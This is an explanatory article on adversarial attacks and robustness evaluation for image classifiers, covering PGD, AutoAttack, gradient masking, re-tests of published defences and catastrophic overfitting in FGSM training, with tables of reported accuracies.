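| FGSM | 62.9% |

APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size and uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. None of the first-placed attacks in the benchmark used a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones separated the step size from the size of the gradient, as PGD does by using only the gradient's sign. Only a few of the best attacks used momentum or Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks. No attack scored 100%, so even the best missed some harmful changes that others found. The true gap may be larger, because the scores don't count harmful changes that every attack missed.

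Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between algorithms. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, one library's APGD scored 97% under the ℓ∞ norm and the original code scored 39.1%. The two versions maximised different losses by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a later report on the same benchmark, describes an attack that scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default of five restarts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets.

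Newer optimisers aren't always designed to find the worst case. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes an attack that rescales each pixel's step using past gradients, with the goal of finding changes on one model that also fool others. The attack beats PGD and APGD on almost all the models tested. But a change can fool other models well without being the most harmful one for the original model, so this result doesn't show that it solves the inner problem better.

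### A solver with a stopping test

PGD and APGD stop after a preset number of steps, whether or not they have reached a peak. Liang and colleagues instead used PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that can handle kinks in the functions. Each iteration works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the curvature from how the gradients changed over earlier steps. This is a quasi-Newton method, which avoids computing second derivatives.
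2. Use the estimate to choose a direction that balances raising the loss against satisfying the constraints.
3. Try different step lengths in that direction until one makes enough progress. This is the line search.
4. Stop if the constraints hold to within a tolerance and a suitably weighted combination of recent gradients is close to zero. The second condition is a test of stationarity, meaning that no small move would improve the result noticeably.

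A stationary point may be only a local maximum, so passing the test doesn't prove that the solver has found the worst case. The test does show whether the search reached a possible maximum or ran out of steps first.

On its own, PyGRANSO was slow because images bring so many constraints. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a lower and an upper limit, which makes 6,144. Liang and colleagues fold these into one. If each constraint has the form cᵢ ≤ 0, the folded version is

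$$\sqrt{\sum_i \max(c_i, 0)^2}\ \le\ 0$$

Folding combines the constraints into one, whose violation is the square root of the sum of the squared individual violations. The folded constraint therefore holds only when every original constraint holds. For example, pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.5 break the limits of 0 and 1 by 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so the folded violation is 0.05. Folding creates a kink, which PyGRANSO can handle. To avoid poor local maxima, the solver also ran briefly from ten random starts and continued only from the best.

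They compared it with APGD on adversarially trained networks. They ran each solver once with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and once with the margin loss, the largest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. In the pooled column, an image counts as robust only if it survived both solvers with both losses. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | APGD, better single loss | APGD, both losses | PyGRANSO, both losses | Pooled |
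|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.06% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.71% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 42.44% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 46.78% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

Pooling gives the lowest accuracy in every row, as it must unless one solver already finds every adversarial example that the others find. But adding PyGRANSO to APGD lowers accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points. Adding a second loss to APGD lowers it by 0.14 to 1.58 points, and this is clearly the larger drop in three of the four rows. The loss also made a large difference to PyGRANSO's results. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, PyGRANSO left accuracy at 88.71% with cross-entropy and 68.20% with the margin loss. Liang and colleagues think the steep gradients of cross-entropy outweighed the constraints.

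FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, looks for the nearest misclassified point by repeatedly treating the boundary between classes as flat. In a test on 88 CIFAR-10 images, PyGRANSO found smaller adversarial changes than FAB on average under the ℓ1 norm (12.02 against 13.92) and slightly smaller ones under ℓ2 (1.00 against 1.02). Under ℓ∞ the averages were equal. PyGRANSO was often faster than FAB but about ten times slower than APGD, which makes it a poor fit for training.

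AutoAttack's default iteration limits stop APGD and FAB too early by this standard. When Liang and colleagues let the attacks run for 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, many runs reached their best value well after the default limit. The number of iterations needed varied from image to image, and even the longer limits were sometimes too short. However, a higher loss affects robust accuracy only if it also changes the model's prediction, and the small gains from pooling suggest that this is fairly rare on these networks.

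### Different solvers, different patterns

Two attacks can be equally successful and still change an image in different ways. Liang and colleagues divided the ℓ1 length of each change by its ℓ2 length to measure how widely it was spread. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is 1 if the attack alters only one of the 3,072 numbers and about 55 if it alters all of them equally. Across 500 ImageNet-100 images, the ratio depended on the norm, as expected, but also on the loss and the solver. With the same norm and loss, it varied more for PyGRANSO than for APGD.

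Their explanation is that, for many images, the usual budgets are much larger than the distance to the nearest harmful change. The allowed region then contains many harmful changes, and different solvers tend to find different ones. They infer that a model trained against PGD under one norm may be robust only to the patterns that appeared in training.

They didn't train any models to test this. Their closest evidence is that two existing ImageNet-100 models, one trained with ℓ2 attacks and one with attacks based on perceived similarity, had 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack. That test changed the norm as well as the pattern, and its budget of 1,200 was nearly three times the average distance of 408 at which PyGRANSO could already fool the second model.

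Carlini and colleagues provide a more direct check, on a very small scale, using Reluplex, an exact solver that covers every perturbation the norm allows. They compared their ordinary MNIST network with a PGD-trained version on the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both. PGD training increased the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, so the protection extended well beyond the particular perturbations PGD had produced. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the distance decreased.

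## How can a weak attack make a model look robust?

A weak attack inflates robust accuracy because it can miss harmful changes to the input. From 2018 onwards, researchers re-tested published defences with better attacks, and accuracy often fell to almost zero. The earlier attacks had usually failed because of gradient masking, which means that the models' gradients no longer pointed to harmful inputs, although such inputs still existed. Networks trained against ordinary PGD lost only a few percentage points in similar tests.

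### How gradients stop being useful

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks and then tested it with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. PGD failed to find changes that fooled the network even at ε = 4.5, a budget large enough to change which digit a person would see. They concluded that PGD was overstating the network's ℓ2 robustness. The first layer had learned to threshold pixels, and they suspected that this hid the gradient, because a small change that doesn't cross a threshold has no effect on the output. An attack that used only the network's predictions, without gradients, showed that it was much less robust than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary network.

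That network's gradient masking arose during training, but other defences cause masking by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this obfuscated gradients and describes three types: shattered gradients, random gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients come from operations that jump or have no derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, with a one for each level the value exceeds and zeros for the rest. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget can still change the code, for example by raising a pixel from 0.68 to 0.71, which adds a one. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense using gradients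 from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0%.

Gradients become random when a defence changes the image or the network differently on each run. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the correct sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 40 gradients has it 90% of the time. Stochastic activation pruning is a defence of this kind that randomly switches off some of the network's units. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step, but Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%.

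Vanishing gradients occur in very long computations. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left. PixelDefend has this problem because it runs a lengthy optimisation to make each image more typical of the training data before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. When Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as if the optimisation left the image unchanged, accuracy fell to 9%.

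A network can also mask its gradients simply by producing very large scores. Let z be the scores and p the probabilities the model computes from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is 5 higher. Then 1 − p_y and the other class's probability, which scale the gradient, are both about 0.0067, still large enough for PGD's sign steps. If we multiply all scores by 100, the lead becomes 500 and both factors shrink to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The model still gives the same answer to every image, but PGD's steps are now zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model where almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

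### Re-tests with better attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to work against an attacker who knows the model's weights, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the remaining two was PGD training. They measured its accuracy under attack at 47% on CIFAR-10 and couldn't invalidate the published claims. The other was claimed to provide only a little robustness.

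At about the same time, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion with different attacks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves.

One of their attacks, SPSA, uses no gradients. It compares the loss at pairs of points a short distance apart, in many random directions, and estimates a slope from the differences. Because the distance isn't vanishingly small, SPSA can detect a change across a jump where the exact gradient is zero. They used it against PixelDefend and JPEG compression, and used gradient attacks on the other defences:

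| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under original type of attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| Trained denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

The denoiser had usable gradients, but its designers had attacked only the classifier and then passed the changed images through the denoiser, which removed much of the attack's effect. Uesato and colleagues instead ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. The defence had earlier won a competition in which the attackers didn't know what they were attacking, so it may still help in that setting.

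PGD training was the only defence in the table not suspected of obscurity. SPSA alone left the PGD-trained network with 51% accuracy, and there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed. This matches the small gaps between PGD and other strong attacks on PGD-trained networks.

### Too few steps and restarts

A defence can also weaken PGD by making the loss uneven, so that many starting points lead only to low peaks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training with a penalty on differences between a model's scores for an image and for its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large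 scores.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three on 1,000 images per dataset. They varied PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted the strongest version from many random points. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they measured:

| Training method | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
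|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two low-compute methods provided almost no robustness. On some images, very few of the 10,000 starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. Mądry and colleagues' restarts ended at similar losses on every image they examined, but we can't assume the same for networks trained in other ways, because other training methods can produce a much less regular loss.

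Adversarial logit pairing stayed robust to stronger attacks on MNIST, although its lead over PGD training is smaller than the sampling error for 1,000 images. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet that is harder than MNIST, where a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%.

An attack can stop improving and still miss adversarial examples, which makes a model look more robust than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested an ensemble of networks trained to differ in how they score the incorrect classes. Its designers had used an attack with ten steps and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps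 lowered it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image gave 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, and repeated runs of it lowered accuracy to 0%.

### When masking weakens the training attack

Masking does more than inflate the test result if the designers also use adversarial training. The inner solver then has the same trouble finding harmful changes as the test attack, so the outer update fits the weights to images that are too easy. (A one-step solver can cause masking by itself, even in an ordinary network.)

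Three defences ended up less robust than plain PGD training for what is probably this reason:

| Defence combined with adversarial training | Published accuracy | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | about 50% | 32% |

All three figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, where PGD training alone gives more than 40%. Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding and attribute its poor result to the weakness of the attack its designers used in training, which was made for the encoding and ran for seven steps.

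Tramèr and colleagues tested the other two. In each layer, k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps constantly and its gradient is accurate only in a tiny region. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image gave a usable direction. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from those that remain. Its designers had trained it against PGD with one random mask per step, while the re-test averaged over 40 masks. Training on the reconstructed images did give ME-Net some robustness, because its classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without adversarial training or the reconstruction step.

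### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Many of these mistakes came from badly chosen settings, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run without any. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** The first step size is 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far.
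- **Targeted APGD.** This uses the same step rule with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** Its search for the nearest misclassified point uses gradients of the scores themselves, so it avoids the saturation of cross-entropy.
- **Square Attack.** This gradient-free random search evaluates the model up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help.

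For correct class y and target class t, the loss in targeted APGD is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. Suppose the four highest scores are 10, 8, 6 and 4, with the correct class first and the target second. The loss is then (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so large scores can't hide the direction as they can with cross-entropy.

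Four CIFAR-10 models show why the parts need to differ. The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack:

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Very large scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
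| Replacement for cross-entropy in training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The cross-entropy attack fails almost completely on the second and third models. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all model, where Square Attack does best because its random changes can cross the jumps. On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result, and combining them with Square Attack adds little. Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack, because in Croce and Hein's tests of models without random components it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

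Those tests covered 49 models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of them. The reduction exceeded ten points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original test, which had used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each. *Auto-ART* (2026) overstates the finding when it describes overestimates of more than ten points "in most cases", because the figures for about three quarters of the models fell by less. For several adversarially trained models, the drop was only two to five points.

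### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test because a fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a model using the k-winners-take-all defence to 18.50%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed specifically for that defence reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%.

Randomised defences also require changes to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and, in Square Attack, evaluated each change by its average effect over 20 runs. They mostly left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness can make the attack fail. With these changes, AutoAttack lowered all nine published robust accuracies they tested, seven of them by more than ten points. One model's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

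Defences that rebuild or purify an image at test time can also cut off the gradients that three of the four attacks need, so the tester must work out which parts of the process to approximate. Even a fully differentiable defence can be hard to test if it changes what counts as a successful attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) addresses classifiers with extra "dummy" classes. A standard attack can push an image out of its correct class and into a dummy class without causing an error.

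For these reasons, the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's best known robust accuracy as well as its accuracy under AutoAttack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

### Attacks built for one defence

A tester designs an adaptive attack after studying the finished defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had undergone some adaptive testing, and substantially lowered the measured robustness of all thirteen. Their attacks were usually simpler than those the original designers had used.

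A common mistake was to maximise a quantity that could rise without causing an error. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector gives 2 and the best wrong one gives 1. If both rise by 3, the attack raises its objective from 1 to 4, but the correct class still wins 5 to 4. So even a perfect optimiser could fail with this objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead used an objective that rewarded each wrong class for scoring above the others, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

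They argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, now make it possible to test that view. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce images that defeat a defence, given its code and the paper describing it. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research projects and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences defeated 21% of them and 54% of the simplified ones.

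Some of the real defences already had published attacks, but giving the agents the attack paper didn't significantly improve their results. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The task suits agents well because a tester can check automatically whether an attack succeeded by running the defended model on the new images. A successful attack doesn't establish whether the defence's underlying idea works, since the benchmark may use a simplified version or poor settings.

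While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues also found that they could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Many published robustness figures may therefore never be independently checked.

### Signs of an inflated figure

Several results can reveal a weak test even when nobody has yet found a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five, and the later re-tests add others:

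- **A one-step attack beats a multi-step one.** More steps should help, so the longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- **Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts.** A drop of a few points is normal even for PGD-trained networks. The drop from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing is not.
- **Attacks without the model's gradients do better.** Images made to fool a different network lowered thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, when the designers' own gradient attack had left it at 80%.
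- **Random sampling finds harmful changes that a gradient attack misses.** Blind guessing should not beat a search that can see the slope.
- **A much larger budget barely helps, or accuracy never reaches zero.** An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust there.
- **Two similar losses give very different results.** In one paper that Tramèr and colleagues examined, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss. The code had left out the sign step, so tiny gradients produced tiny moves.

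Designers can misread even a clear sign of gradient masking. One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5 and cited the decline in accuracy up to that budget as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and reduced the defense's accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used the same test correctly on networks that read ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy against a multi-step attack that could change every pixel to any value, so the researchers concluded that its gradients were masked and looked for a better loss.

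Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a robustness figure is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have begun to treat Athalye and colleagues' five signs as a complete test, although some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show them. The checks also require comparing more than one attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) trains its hardened models with FGSM and also uses FGSM as its main gradient test, so the gradient-test part of its security score gives little information about robustness to stronger attacks.

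## What goes wrong when training uses a one-step attack?

Training against a one-step attack can produce a network that resists that attack but not stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, such a network is often fairly robust at first. Then, within an epoch, its accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM rises. By that point, the loss around each image has become so curved that a single step no longer finds harmful changes. The evidence for this is good, but researchers still disagree about what causes the curvature.

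### More accurate under attack than without it

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM had no robustness to PGD. Their full results add clean accuracy and an ordinarily trained network for comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
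| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is almost five points more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, so the attack corrects more mistakes than it causes. Mądry and colleagues note that at budgets smaller than the 8/255 used here, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same changes as PGD.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found that a network could classify attacked ImageNet images more accurately than clean ones, and they called this label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network was right about an image attacked using the true label but wrong about the same image attacked without it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its change to the image depends on that label. The paper suggested that a one-step change is predictable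 enough for the network to learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took several steps.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended one-step attacks that don't use the true label. They trained with one that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely, but this didn't make the network robust to attacks with more steps. At a budget of 16 pixel levels, the network kept 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under a version with twenty small steps, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training. Label leaking may explain why attacked images become easier to classify than clean ones, but it can't explain this lack of robustness.

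*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels. It suggests that the leaking instead occurs because input gradients become slightly negatively correlated at small budgets, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it.

The formula for training against FGSM shows how a network can reach a low training loss without becoming robust:

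$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,\ x_i+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)),\ y_i\big)$$

The weights θ appear in both the loss and the attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that a flexible enough network can therefore minimise this loss in two ways. Its loss can be low throughout the budget, as intended, or its gradients can lead FGSM to a harmless point while harmful ones remain nearby. The second happened in the curved example from the first section, where the step jumped over the peak. The outer update treats the attacked images as fixed, so it doesn't push the weights directly towards this degenerate solution, but the loss doesn't penalise it either.

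Training with FGSM made the attack itself weaker. In the paper's experiments, even undefended networks easily classified the images FGSM produced using the trained network. If that network had only learned to recognise FGSM's changes, those changes should still have fooled other networks.

### A random start and a sudden collapse

FGSM training had a poor reputation until Wong and colleagues made it work with a random start. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, their recipe for each batch is:

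1. Draw a random change between −8/255 and 8/255 for every number in the image.
2. Take one FGSM step of size 10/255 from there.
3. Clip the total change to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the result.

They tested variations of the recipe with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
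| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Start from the previous batch's changes, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training because its 46.06% robust accuracy matches the best earlier results. But PGD-7 did 4.6 points better when it used the same fast training schedule. FGSM's advantage is that it trains faster, taking 12 minutes in this run compared with 69 for PGD-7. Half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run reduced both times. With just enough epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, FGSM took about 6 minutes and PGD-7 about 17.

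Training with a one-step attack can produce real robustness. On a small MNIST network, an exact solver confirmed 96.8% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

The two rows with 0.00% show catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Unlike ordinary overfitting to the training images, this is a gap in accuracy between the training attack and stronger ones. Wong and colleagues found that steps larger than 11/255 cause it, and that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make it more likely. They could detect it by running five-step PGD on a single training batch after each epoch. Stopping training at that point preserves some robustness, but clean accuracy is low because the network has had little training.

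A random start doesn't remove the problem at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it raises the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Without it, FGSM changes almost every input value by exactly ε in one direction or the other, so the network is never trained on changes in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the attack tended to find these intermediate changes.

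Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this lack of variety causes the collapse. They trained against PGD-10 but moved the change to each input value out to +ε or −ε before the weight update, so the network saw no intermediate changes. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. Lack of variety therefore doesn't cause the collapse by itself.

They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter. For an image with d numbers and a step size α, its average ℓ2 length is at most

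$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With α = 1.25ε, as in the recipe, this length is 0.89ε√d, about the same as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With α = 2ε, it is the full ε√d, because the step reaches the edge of the budget from any starting point. This fits the failure at 16/255. Shorter perturbations help because the error of a linear approximation to a smooth loss grows roughly with the square of the distance.

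A shorter FGSM step without any randomness works almost as well as a random start. With early stopping, a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. This suggests that the length of the change to the input matters, but length can't be the whole explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) note in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a later one-step method avoids the collapse with larger changes.

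### Gradient alignment

FGSM solves the inner problem exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

where η is a random change within the budget. The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, as they do when the loss is a straight line, and 0 if they are at right angles.

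A CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Until then, FGSM had been almost as good as PGD at maximizing the loss, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Within one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

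Such a filter can greatly change the gradient's direction when noise is added to the image. Suppose a network applies a single filter to 100 patches of the image, with equal output weights. Each patch contributes to the gradient only if its ReLU unit is active. The cosine between the gradients with and without noise is then the number of patches active in both cases, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active in each. If four patches are active on the clean image and 49 on the noisy one, with two in common, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14.

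These measurements don't establish whether the curvature causes the collapse or merely accompanies it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by adding a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If curvature causes the collapse, keeping the gradients aligned should prevent it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255, and a 200-epoch run didn't collapse either. It also prevented collapse in two-step PGD training, which otherwise collapses at large budgets. The penalty made FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through the gradients.

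The order of events also supports this explanation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient alignment started to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD.

But GradAlign doesn't always work. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained with it three times at 16/255, and every run collapsed. This is evidence against the explanation only if the gradients stayed aligned in those runs. Otherwise, the penalty failed to keep them aligned. Either way, whether GradAlign prevents the collapse depends on the training setup. GradAlign also doesn't explain why the loss becomes curved.

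### Weights that drift while the loss stays flat

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for an answer in the weights. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two versions every 100 batches: the current weights and a running average of them. Each update moves the average 0.05% of the way towards the current weights. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs, and most of it happened between two neighbouring checkpoints:

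| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On lines measured after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, most steeply 60% to 80% of the way to the current weights.

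Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed region because the training loss is almost flat in that direction. Random variation between batches moves them there, and the gradient does almost nothing to move them back.

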